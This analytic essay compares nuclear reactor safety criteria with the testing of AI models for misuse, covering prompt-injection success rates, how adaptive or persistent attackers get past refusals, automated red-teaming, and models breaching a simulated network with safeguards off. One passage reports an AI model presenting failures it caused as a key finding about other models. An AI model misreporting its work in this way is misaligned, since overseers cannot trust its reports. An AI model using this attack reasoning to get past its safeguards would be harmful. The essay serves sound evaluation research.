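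Testers should then run the same procedure on a stronger model. If its score keeps rising at levels of effort where the first model's score stays flat, the tasks are solvable and the tools work. Separate teams should also try to raise the first model's score with parallel attempts, other tools and further training. If no team raises it by more than a margin set in advance, the plateau is reasonable evidence of a limit on what attackers with fewer resources than those teams could get from the model.

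To attach a confidence level, testers would need to know how often such plateaus have held. Suppose they had used the same rule to identify 59 plateaus in earlier models, and after two years of other teams trying to beat them, no score had risen beyond the margin. If the new model were like a random draw from the same population as those 59, the testers could say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of such plateaus hold for two years.

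Nobody appears to have collected such a record, and the comparison with earlier models would be hard to defend. A record from before November 2025 would have consisted largely of models whose measured capability levelled off early on hacking tasks, so it would have been a poor guide to the models that came next.

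## Can test prompts stand for the people who will use and attack the system?

Reactor analysts draw their inputs at random from ranges they have had to justify. AI testers usually write their prompts themselves or take them from a public benchmark, so the prompts are not a random sample of the requests the model will receive. A clean result may therefore not apply to those requests. Attackers add a different difficulty, because they search for requests that work instead of drawing them at random from any population.

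### A clean result on the wrong population

Suppose a model gives dangerous answers to only one kind of request, which makes up 0.1% of the test population but 90% of the requests in use. A test of 520 random prompts has a 59% chance of including no such request and so finding no failures. Once released, the model would give dangerous answers to 90% of requests. A larger test would probably catch this model, but would probably miss one whose weakness was even rarer among the test prompts. Kaur concludes more generally that finding no failures on one distribution puts no upper limit on the failure rate under another, unless testers add an assumption that links the two.

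The simplest such assumption is a cap on how much the two distributions differ. If no prompt is more than r times as likely in use as in the test, then

failure rate in use ≤ r × failure rate in the test

With r = 10, the bound of 0.57% from 520 clean random prompts would become 5.7% for real use. With r = 175, it would exceed 100%, so the test would establish nothing about real use. If some real requests could never have appeared in the test, no finite value of r is large enough.

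Testers who know the mix of real requests can avoid the cap by testing each kind separately and weighting the results by how common each kind is, much as Yu and colleagues weighted the states of a reactor's emergency pumps. They then need a large enough sample of every kind, including the rare ones.

Kaur measured how far two public benchmarks are from ordinary use by comparing AdvBench and the 400 prompts of HarmBench, a similar benchmark, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Kaur converted every prompt into a list of numbers in two ways, one based on its words and one on a neural network's representation of its meaning. With both methods, benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other (0.18 and 0.19) as to the real queries (0.057 and 0.055). On two other measures, the benchmarks were about as far from each other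 as from the real queries, so combining them would not represent ordinary use.

Lists of harmful requests differ from everyday questions by design, so testers cannot treat a failure rate on these benchmarks as the rate that ordinary users will experience. Ordinary users may well see fewer failures, since most of them ask for nothing dangerous.

Kaur warns that the comparison does not cover attackers' traffic. A benchmark could differ greatly from ordinary use but closely resemble real attacks, which is what its designers want. Checking this would require a large collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none that is public. Kaur thinks building one should come before enlarging the existing benchmarks.

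Developers can sample test prompts from their own traffic, as Williams and colleagues did at OpenAI, and for ordinary use this solves much of the problem. It helps less with attacks because they are rare. If one conversation in 100,000 is a serious attack, a random sample of 100,000 conversations has a 37% chance of containing none. A developer can search the logs for attacks instead, but will miss those that its monitoring did not recognise. The logs also only show what people tried against earlier models, and they may attack a new model differently.

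How often an attack succeeds also depends on the product built around the model. According to a VentureBeat report on Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a model released in February 2026, testers tried attacks that place hostile instructions in the material an AI agent reads. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. Testing only the coding environment would not have revealed this weakness.

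### Many prompts from one template

Prompts that share a template also make a benchmark's effective sample smaller than its length suggests. The formula behind Kaur's correction is

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of prompts, m is the number per template, and ρ is the correlation between answers to prompts from the same template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so the effective sample size is about 29% of n. By this formula, a tester who wants the equivalent of 59 independent prompts needs 201.

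Adding variants of the same templates helps less and less. If a benchmark has 21 templates and the correlation is 0.1, its effective size cannot exceed 21 / 0.1 = 210 however many variants its writers add, so they would have to write new templates to go beyond that.

The correction is rough, and for a formal bound Kaur recommends a statistical model in which the failure rate varies between templates. Suppose an AI model at the edge of the criterion, with an average failure rate of 5%, is tested with 75 prompts, 25 from each of three templates. If the prompts were independent, the chance of seeing no failures would be 2%. With a correlation of 0.1 within templates, it is about 15%. The test has more than the required 59 prompts, but it would pass this AI model about three times as often as the 95/95 criterion allows. Reactor analysts avoid the problem by drawing a new set of inputs for every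 run.

### What a 5% failure rate is worth to an attacker

The 95/95 criterion allows up to 5% of outcomes to exceed the limit without identifying them. In a reactor this is tolerable partly because the postulated accident is rare, and partly because the conditions when a pipe breaks are largely a matter of chance, so an accident has no tendency to occur under the worst 5% of them. Someone who wants dangerous output from an AI model will search for the 5% and can try again after every refusal.

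Suppose an attacker submits random requests from a population in which 5% succeed. The chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − 0.95^k. This is the same arithmetic as in Wilks' formula, so 59 attempts give the attacker a 95% chance of success, and 100 attempts give a 99.4% chance. A model that only just meets the criterion therefore offers almost no protection against an attacker who has time to make 100 attempts.

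Testers can work out how many prompts they would need to protect against such an attacker. To keep the chance of any success in k random attempts below 5%, the failure rate p has to satisfy (1 − p)^k ≥ 0.95. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence takes

k × ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4 × k

clean prompts. An attacker who makes 100 attempts requires a test of 5,841 prompts, and attackers who together make a million attempts require one of about 58 million.

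Real attempts are not independent, which can help the defender. In the graphical setting that VentureBeat describes, the success rate rose from 17.8% for one attempt to 78.6% by the 200th. If every attempt had had an independent 17.8% chance, the rate would have passed 78.6% at the eighth attempt. Some targets must have been much harder to attack than others, so repeated attempts on them achieved less. Even with safeguards switched on, however, the rate reached 57.1% by the 200th attempt. A test that allowed one attempt per target would therefore have greatly understated the risk from a persistent attacker. Angell and colleagues found the same problem when they repeated harmful requests.

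An attacker who learns from failures can do much better than one who tries requests at random. Imagine a million equally likely requests, of which exactly one works. An attacker picking at random each time would need about three million tries for a 95% chance of finding it. If the attacker could tell from each refusal which half of the remaining requests contained the one that works, 20 tries would be enough, because halving a million 20 times leaves a single request. Refusals seldom reveal that much, but an attacker's chances still depend on both how many requests work and how much each failure reveals about where to look next. A 95/95 statement limits the share of requests that work, but not how much an attacker can learn from failures.

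Once an attacker has found a request that works, they can reuse it in every later attempt. A failure rate of one in a million in the test then becomes 100% for that attacker, so r, the cap in the linking assumption, would have to be a million. Better sampling cannot fix this. A sample of last month's traffic may represent next month's ordinary users, but attackers choose their requests according to the weaknesses of the model they are attacking. The forecasts of rare failures by Jones and colleagues assume that attackers do not adapt in this way.

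*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that, on small models too, attacks that adapt to the defence succeed more often than fixed ones. On one open model, the most successful fixed attack on each defence worked 21.7% of the time on average, compared with 41.8% for the most successful adaptive attack. On another model the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Some of the defences that had looked strongest against fixed attacks failed up to half the time against adaptive ones, so the fixed test was a poor guide even to which defence was best.

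### How nuclear regulators treat sabotage

Nuclear plants also have to withstand deliberate attacks. For these, the NRC describes an adversary and requires plant owners to defend against it, rather than asking for a random sample. The description, called the design basis threat, is in 10 CFR 73.1, *Purpose and scope* (eCFR). The adversaries have military training, are willing to die, and know enough about the plant to identify the equipment they need to destroy. They may have help from an insider. The regulation also lists their weapons, explosives and vehicles, and includes cyberattacks. More precise figures, such as the number of attackers, are secret.

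When the agency last rewrote this description after the attacks of 11 September 2001, some members of the public complained that it did not cover every conceivable attack. NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007) explains that it was never meant to, because there is "no theoretical limit" to the attacks someone could think of. Testers who try to list every way of eliciting a capability have the same problem. Instead of listing every attack, NRC staff consider tactics that potential adversaries have used, discussed or trained for, and law enforcement and intelligence agencies review the result.

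Data on past attacks helped the NRC define the adversary, but nobody used them to calculate what share of attacks a plant would survive. To choose the size of the attacking force, the NRC analysed how many people took part in hundreds of terrorist attacks, including a few very large ones. Deciding what counted as one attack required judgement. Several commenters wanted the force to be comparable to the 19 hijackers of 2001. The NRC disagreed, citing a government report that described four separate but coordinated hijackings, although the FBI had counted them as a single act.

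The design basis threat also depends on what the agency thinks private guards can reasonably handle. About 820 of the 919 comments it received asked it to consider barriers against aircraft, but it excluded air attacks because stopping them would take military weapons. It relied instead on other federal agencies to prevent such attacks and on plant owners to limit the damage. Some possible attacks are therefore outside the design basis threat. A plant that meets the requirement is protected against the adversary described in the regulation, but it depends on others for protection against stronger ones.

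The regulations require "high assurance" of protection but don't define it as a percentage. NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements*, a rule proposed in June 2026, would change the standard to "reasonable assurance", which the commission has considered equivalent since 2016. The proposal would also let plant owners look for combinations of equipment that the postulated adversary could destroy and whose loss would release enough radiation to exceed the reference doses. An owner who could show that no such combinations exist, without counting on guards or operators to intervene, would be exempt from most of the physical security rule. The soundness of that exemption would depend on how accurately the adversary was described.

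### Mock attacks

The NRC tests these defences by searching for weaknesses. Its inspectors spend a week at the plant studying the defences, then write attack scenarios aimed at possible weaknesses. A mock adversary force, with the attributes of the design basis threat, plans and rehearses the attack, and about two weeks later carries it out against the plant's guards with simulated weapons. The owner may object beforehand that a scenario is unrealistic or exceeds the design basis threat.

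NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* lists 33 such exercises in 2025, nearly all at power plants. The defence was effective in 30, marginal in one and ineffective in two. These results show that the exercises still find weaknesses after two decades, but they don't estimate the share of real attacks that would fail, because the inspectors chose scenarios that would be difficult for each site. In a 2026 background paper, NRC staff wrote that the exercises continue to reveal weaknesses that are hard to see in the written security plans.

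Lyman (2026), of the Union of Concerned Scientists, writes in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* that 27 of the 57 plants tested by 1998 failed to stop mock attackers, even though their owners had strengthened security in advance. By Lyman's count, about 5% to 10% of plants still fail each year.

The value of such a search depends on who designs it. At present NRC inspectors write the scenarios with little input from the plant. Industry bodies manage the mock adversary forces, supervised by the inspectors and military advisers. In April 2026 the commission decided to give plant owners a larger part in writing the scenarios, according to its secretary's memorandum, Safford's *Staff Requirements* (2026). After the current three-year cycle, the NRC is to observe an exercise run by the owner instead of conducting its own. NRC staff have also developed a scoring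 system that caps how many attributes of the design basis threat one scenario may use.

Lyman objects that owners who run their own exercises have too many opportunities to favour the defenders. The commission sees its changes as making inspections more efficient, and it told staff to adjust their oversight promptly if performance declines. But if owners design easier attacks, the results will improve even if security stays the same or gets worse, and the agency may not notice a decline. A developer that designs the attacks on its own model has a similar conflict of interest.

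### Evidence that testers search as well as attackers

AI testers can also search instead of sampling. They can adapt and automate their attacks, and make as many attempts as they can pay for without anyone blocking their accounts. A developer's own testers may also have access to the model's internal workings. A clean result from an intensive search is therefore better evidence about attackers than one from a fixed list, but how much better depends on how the search compares with an attacker's.

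An automated search can produce attacks that work less well than known ones. *AutoDojo* (2026) describes a system that generates new attacks to test the defences of AI agents. Against a number of defences, its attacks succeeded less often than a simple fixed attack. Most of these defences were weak anyway, and the rules of the test did not allow the system to fall back on known attacks. A real attacker could use whichever attack worked better, and one with more attempts, or more feedback on each attempt, might succeed more often than either. A tester who reported only the automated search's results would have understated the risk in these cases.

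Scores on public attack benchmarks have improved. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an outside benchmark of hidden-instruction attacks. This is good evidence that the model resists that benchmark's attacks better than its predecessors did, but weaker evidence that it would resist new attacks built by people who study Mythos 5 itself.

One way to check a search is to hide known weaknesses in a model and count how many the testers find, as Kaur suggests with a positive control for capabilities. Someone other than the testers should choose the weaknesses, and some should be kinds the testers have not met before. Otherwise the check measures only how well they find what they already know how to look for. For the same reason, Kaur wants developers to report how much more often attacks succeed when they come from unfamiliar families than from familiar ones.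 A large gap would mean the defence had adapted to the test.

Testers can also estimate how many weaknesses remain unfound by comparing the findings of two teams that work separately. If each team finds 20 weaknesses and 10 of them are the same, a formula that ecologists use to count animals gives an estimated total of 20 × 20 / 10 = 40. The teams have found 30 between them, so about 10 remain. The estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that all weaknesses are equally easy to find. If the teams have read the same papers, their findings will overlap more and the estimate will be too low. An overlap of 20 out of 20 could mean that nothing is left, or that both teams missed the same things.

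The most direct evidence would come from real attacks after release. Developers could record every successful attack that they or outsiders discover, and check whether their testers had found the same weakness beforehand. If the testers had found nearly all of them over many releases, and the attackers matched the threat model, a search that found no weaknesses in the next model would deserve considerable trust. The record has to include the effort behind each attack, because a test designed for amateur attackers isn't meant to find a weakness that took a government team a year.

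Such a record would still be incomplete, since attackers who succeed have good reason to keep quiet. Developers can offer rewards for reports, but these mainly attract people willing to disclose what they find. Testers would therefore have to treat the record's count of missed weaknesses as a minimum.

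## Does AI evaluation have anything like a validated physics code?

However thoroughly testers search, they only get a test result, while a regulator wants to know about harm. In a reactor analysis, engineers can bridge the corresponding gap with the physics code, because it is based on conservation laws and they know from experiments roughly how large its errors are.

An AI equivalent would convert test scores into a real-world prediction, such as the chance that a group with given skills and money could break into a certain kind of network. Its developers would also need evidence about the remaining error in its predictions, which Mendizábal Sanz calls D in his equation for reactor codes.

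### Benchmarks as a stand-in for real work

The simplest approach is to assume that a model with a higher benchmark score will also do better at real work, including harmful work. Epoch AI has checked this on tasks from its own employees' daily work. In November 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of Epoch's capability index, which combines many benchmarks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Kelly Hong, 2026) reports how these two and four other models did on the tasks, which were graded by hand against the standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, and none of the six models met the standard.

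A prediction based on the index alone would be the same for both models, so it would be wrong by at least 8.5 points for one of them. An error of that size can matter a lot. Suppose a harmful project has ten steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 65% of the time would finish 1.3% of such projects, while one that gets each step right 82% of the time would finish 13.7%. Real steps are not independent, and people can retry a step that fails, so the true difference could be much smaller than tenfold, and it would be hard to work out from the scores.

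*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that a score of 65% means the model's output met 65% of the items on the list Epoch would use to judge an employee. A supervisor would have rejected work with that score or sent it back. The items it met may have been the easier ones. In one pilot experiment, the earlier GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so few tokens that 22% of the runs returned no answer, and then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A single mistake like this could ruin a harmful project that otherwise went well, but it would barely change an average over many items.

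Epoch's tasks come from one employer, and another test of professional work reverses Epoch's ranking of the two models. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, cybersecurity and biology, although they considered it bad at software engineering. Which model is better at real work therefore depends on whose work is tested, and a regulator would still have to find out which set of tasks more closely resembles an attacker's work.

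Over longer periods, benchmark scores and performance on real work do improve together. The Remote Labor Index measures how many freelance projects AI agents complete to a standard that a paying client would accept. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects when the index was released, and that Fable 5 later completed 15.8% with the help of better software. A regulator can reasonably expect a model with much higher benchmark scores to be more capable in practice, but cannot tell from the scores how much more capable. The regulator needs to know this if the model is close to a danger threshold.

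### Extending a trend in task length

AISI tracks progress in hacking by a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes at an 80% success rate. It estimated a time horizon of 16 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.

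In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had lowered the estimate to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two later models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether these results were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

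These revisions greatly change a forecast. If the time horizon doubles every 8 months, it grows 2.8-fold in a year and 8-fold in two years. If it doubles every 4.7 months, it grows 5.9-fold in a year and 34-fold in two years. A developer who used the slower trend to decide when to test again could have waited far too long.

Two checks had supported the February estimate. When AISI left out any one model, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and METR's separate data on software tasks implied 4.2 months. These checks showed that the existing data were consistent with each other, but could not show that the next models would follow the same curve. AISI cautions that the curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law.

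The errors were also on the dangerous side. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports that hacking capabilities advanced faster in 2026 than AISI had forecast, even though AISI kept revising its forecasts upwards. NRC staff would expect developers to improve a reactor code with errors like these before using it for a full-size plant. AISI could add a safety margin to its forecasts, but would have to base its size on a short history of misses.

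### When models solve the longest tasks

To estimate a time horizon, AISI needs some tasks on which the model succeeds more than 80% of the time and some on which it succeeds less often. AISI is running out of the harder tasks. Its longest hacking task would take an expert 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. Even with the token limit, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth as well after AISI removed the limit.

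These models' success rates presumably fall at some task length beyond 12 hours. But the results fit a fall at 15 hours about as well as one at 15 weeks, so the upper error bar is very large and depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve. Without the token limit, AISI cannot calculate a time horizon at all. Engineers would have the same problem with a thermometer that stopped at 1000°C. It would give the same reading for cladding at 1050°C and at 1500°C, although only the first is within the legal limit of 1204°C.

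Six tasks are also too few to establish a success rate of 80%. A model that could solve only 61% of all tasks of this length would still have about a 5% chance of solving six chosen at random. By Wilks' formula, AISI would need the model to solve at least 14 different tasks, with no failures, to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is 80% or more. Repeating the same six would not help, because the uncertainty is about how the model would do on other tasks.

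AISI keeps the token limit so that it can compare old and new models. METR has had similar difficulties. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

A test that models always pass can still justify restricting them, because they have clearly crossed any threshold within its range. But the test cannot support a claim that a model is below a higher threshold, such as the ability to carry out an attack that would take an expert several weeks.

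### From a simulated network to a real one

AISI has responded by building harder tests. It spent five months on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both models solved the test in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

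If the runs were independent, 12 successes in 12 runs show with 95% confidence that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds at least 78% of the time on this network under these conditions. To estimate its success rate against real companies from this result, an analyst would have to know how much each difference between the test and reality affects that rate.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several differences that made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and one of the usual Windows protections was off. A setup mistake also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first.

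Other differences made the test harder. Real networks often contain old, poorly maintained systems. Peter Haigh, of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. An attacker could also use better software, spend more money or guide the model. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, and it described its results as "a floor, not a ceiling", as The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports.

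The success rate would be an upper bound on the real one if all these differences made the test easier than reality, and a lower bound if they all made it harder. Some make it easier and others harder, by unknown amounts, so the rate is neither. Haigh therefore warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

Testers can measure some of these differences by changing one condition at a time, much as reactor engineers do in separate-effects tests. Mathur reports that AISI plans to test models starting both outside and inside the network, which should show how much an attacker gains from already being inside. Adding human defenders in some runs would show how much they reduce the attacker's success rate.

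### Trials of people working with AI

A randomised trial measures what people achieve with and without AI, so researchers do not have to infer this from the model's own scores. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial of laboratory work in a dangerous domain, held in the Boston area in the summer of 2025. Researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Over eight weeks, the participants worked without guidance on tasks that mimic steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless stand-ins. The models ran without their usual safety filters, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

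The main outcome was whether a participant completed a sequence of three tasks. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group's rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI access might therefore have cut the completion rate by about three quarters or raised it to 2.6 times the rate without AI. If the rate without AI is 6.6%, the upper end implies that about 17% of people with AI would complete the sequence.

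The trial found no significant benefit but did not rule out a large one. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues had planned for much higher completion rates, and with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. If 6% of each group completed the sequence, a trial would need about 250 people per group for its 95% interval to exclude a doubling of the rate, according to a standard approximation.

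Other results favoured the AI group. In one of the three tasks, growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the data, the researchers fitted a model to all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests a modest benefit, but it is weaker evidence than an analysis planned in advance would be.

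Tests on a computer gave a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve with either AI models of the same generation or the internet alone. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The study was small and only partly randomised. Forty-seven participants were in one condition each, while the other ten alternated between working with AI and without it. Even so, the benefit was too large to dismiss as chance.

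If the same factor had applied in the laboratory, it would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 27%. The AI group's actual rate was 5.2%. The two studies measured different things, so their results do not contradict each other, but the first would have been a poor predictor of the second. In a companion survey to the laboratory trial, experts and experienced forecasters also overestimated the effect of AI, predicting completion rates of 12% without it and 27% with it.

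One possible explanation is that novices cannot tell when a model's advice is wrong, or do not know what to ask. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often scored higher than novices who used them. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. More skilled users might therefore have achieved more with the same models. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

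A trial like this also estimates the average benefit to its participants, but a safety claim has to cover the most capable people in the threat model. CSIS recommends separate comparisons for novices, experts, organisations and states. A trial of experts would need fewer participants if more of them completed the task, but experts are much harder to recruit.

### No counterpart to peak cladding temperature

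Reactor analysts can reduce a complicated accident to a few physical quantities, above all the peak cladding temperature, and the limits on these quantities have a physical meaning.

For AI misuse, *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures three quantities instead of one. It uses multiple-choice questions to test what a model knows about hazardous subjects, an automated attacker to test how well the model resists pressure over several turns, and ratings to assess how usable its answers are when it complies. The paper tests 12 commercial models on chemistry and biology.

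The three measures were only weakly to moderately related. Models with similar knowledge differed greatly in how well they resisted pressure, and when the more resistant models did comply, their answers were no less usable. No single measure could therefore substitute for the others. Jin and colleagues also decline to add them up, because knowledge is measured on a statistical ability scale, resistance and severity are scored in points on a scoring guide, and the frequency of refusals is a percentage.

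Different units would not be a problem if researchers knew how the quantities combine. A reactor code calculates a temperature from pressures, flow rates and power levels, despite their different units, by using the physical laws that relate them. No comparable law relates a model's knowledge and refusals to the chance that someone causes harm.

Multiplying the frequency of harmful answers by their severity can give the same score to models that pose different risks. Suppose model A complies with 2% of requests and its answers have a severity of 90 out of 100, while model B complies with 30% and its answers have a severity of 6. Both have an average severity of 1.8 per request. But an attacker who can make 150 independent attempts has a 95% chance of getting a severe answer from model A, and may never get one from model B.

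A regulator could avoid combining the scores by setting a separate limit for each, as the reactor rule does for temperature, oxidation and hydrogen, but it would need to know what level of each score makes harm feasible. The scores would also have to be accurate in absolute terms. Jin and colleagues used an AI model as the grader, and on a 100-point scale it scored resistance 23.8 points higher than human experts did and severity 18.4 points higher. It put the models in roughly the same order as the experts, so Jin and colleagues use it to rank models but not to measure absolute risk. A regulator would need the absolute measure, because a ranking cannot show whether even the safest model is safe enough.

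### What record of prediction would be convincing

Reactor codes also began as rough empirical models, and it took until 1988 for regulators to accept realistic calculations in place of the pessimistic ones of 1974. One could argue that AI evaluation is at the stage reactor analysis had reached in 1974, and that its predictions will likewise improve as experiments accumulate.

This is partly right, since a method can be useful before anyone fully understands why it works. But conservation laws already limited how wrong the early reactor codes could be. Their developers could also keep using old experiments, because water boils the same way from one decade to the next. AI developers had already released newer models by the time the results of the 2025 laboratory trial came out, so researchers would need to show that findings from one generation of models apply to the next.

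The closest counterpart to code validation is work by Williams and colleagues at OpenAI, who checked their predictions after each release. But they predicted misbehaviour in conversations, not harm in the world.

To validate a method that predicts harm from test scores, researchers would have to publish its predictions before anyone measures the outcomes. For each new model, they could predict how often a specified group would complete a specified task with and without the model, and give an interval for each rate. An independent team would then measure the rates. The method should be more accurate than simple alternatives, such as asking experts or assuming the new model will perform like the last one. It should also work at several levels of realism, from a small simulated network to a real, defended one whose owner has agreed to the attack.

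Researchers would have to count underestimates of harm separately from overestimates. If the method never underestimated the harmful outcome in 59 independent comparisons, they could say with 95% confidence that it avoids underestimating it in at least 95% of comparable cases. In biology, 59 trials as large as the one in Boston would need about 9,000 participants. Comparisons in hacking would be much cheaper. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost $168, according to Help Net Security, although tests with human attackers and defenders would cost far more.

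Real incidents could add to the record. The Jakarta Post reports that AI-assisted cyberattacks have recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department. But to compare these incidents with a predicted success rate, researchers would also need to know how many attacks failed, what skills the attackers had and which models they used.

A method is therefore likely to be trusted for hacking sooner than for biology. The comparisons would have to include sudden improvements, such as the one from GPT-5.6 Sol, which never solved Zero Energy, to GPT-6 Astra, which solved it in every completed run. A method that had been accurate only during steady progress could fail at the next sudden improvement, when a regulator would need it most.

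## Which parts of the nuclear framework could be kept

A developer has no sound basis for certifying that a model is "95/95 safe", because nobody can yet convert a test score into a probability of harm and testers cannot list every way of eliciting a capability. But random sampling is only one part of a reactor analysis, and some of the other parts would be useful in AI testing even without a code that simulates the physics.

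An intermediate position is to keep the structure of the nuclear analysis but stop using the 95/95 criterion to decide whether a model has a dangerous capability. Testers would still calculate coverage and confidence, but only for narrow claims about the conditions they had sampled. They would need other evidence to argue that attackers could not do better than the testers had, and would state separately how sure they were of that argument.

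Parts of this already exist. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a chapter on safety and security for developers of the most capable models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that following the code is voluntary, but it helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Large developers also publish safety frameworks that describe which capabilities would worry them and how they would respond.

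### Searching over choices and sampling the rest

Reactor analysts fix the pipe break at the worst size they can find and then sample the remaining inputs. AI testers could similarly separate what an attacker controls from the random variation in the model's output between runs. An attacker controls the prompts, tools, token budget, any further training and the number of attempts. Testers would first search for the attacker's best options, then keep the best setup they found unchanged and run it many times.

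The second stage needs fresh runs because the results used to pick the best setup tend to overstate its success rate. Suppose testers try 20 setups ten times each, and every setup has a true success rate of 10%. There is a 77% chance that at least one setup succeeds three or more times, which would make its success rate look at least three times as high as it is. Freezing the setup prevents testers from switching to a weaker one when successes start to appear.

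Some uncertainties are hard to classify as either chance or the attacker's choice. The target network's defences could count as chance, but an attacker who scans thousands of companies can pick the weakest. In doubtful cases, testers should treat the factor as the attacker's choice, which makes the search larger and the result more pessimistic.

The weak point is the search, because nobody can show that it found the best setup. Testers can use more resources than the attackers could, and they can try their procedure on a model known to have the capability, but neither step yields a percentage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, treats any one-time elicitation of a frontier model as a lower bound on what the model can do, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*.

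The EU Code sets a minimum for the search. Its appendices, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, require developers to at least match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model. They call 20 business days a suitable minimum for most evaluations and normally also require outside evaluators. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight developers' practices with the Code. It lists methods such as using flexible token limits in hacking tests and reporting the results of five attempts in weapons-related tests. Matching one attacker is a low standard, though, because an equally skilled attacker has up to an even chance of finding a better method than the testers.

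### Limits set by someone other than the developer

For a reactor, the regulator names the accident, the quantity to calculate and the limit before anyone runs the simulation code. An AI regulator could do the same. It might require that five people with ordinary computing skills, $10,000, a month and access to the model succeed no more than 5% of the time in breaking into a network with stated defences. It would publish the limit but keep the test tasks secret, so that developers could not train their models to do badly on them.

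The regulator would need intelligence about attackers, much as the NRC does for its design basis threat. It would also need staff who understand the models. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wanted the EU's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people for this kind of work.

Developers currently set the limits themselves. The European Commission's Code requires measurable capability levels, including at least one that the model has not reached, but each company defines its own. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets its own levels, and an outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, concludes that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group makes recommendations and the company's leadership makes the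 final decision.

The verdict can depend heavily on how a company defines its limit. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a threshold for AI that automates research. Models reach it if they could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles its pace for reasons that probably include automated research. Anthropic revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November the company announced it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models". A day earlier, it had published an assessment that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the announcement was about the company's overall progress and the assessment was about a single model.

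Anthropic publishes its revisions, and it declared the threshold met without waiting for a current model to cross it, so it does not appear to have moved the limit to avoid an unwelcome result. But an outsider would have found it hard to predict that decision from the threshold's definition. In the nuclear case, a reactor analyst and a regulator agree on what 2200°F means, even though they may disagree about a calculated temperature.

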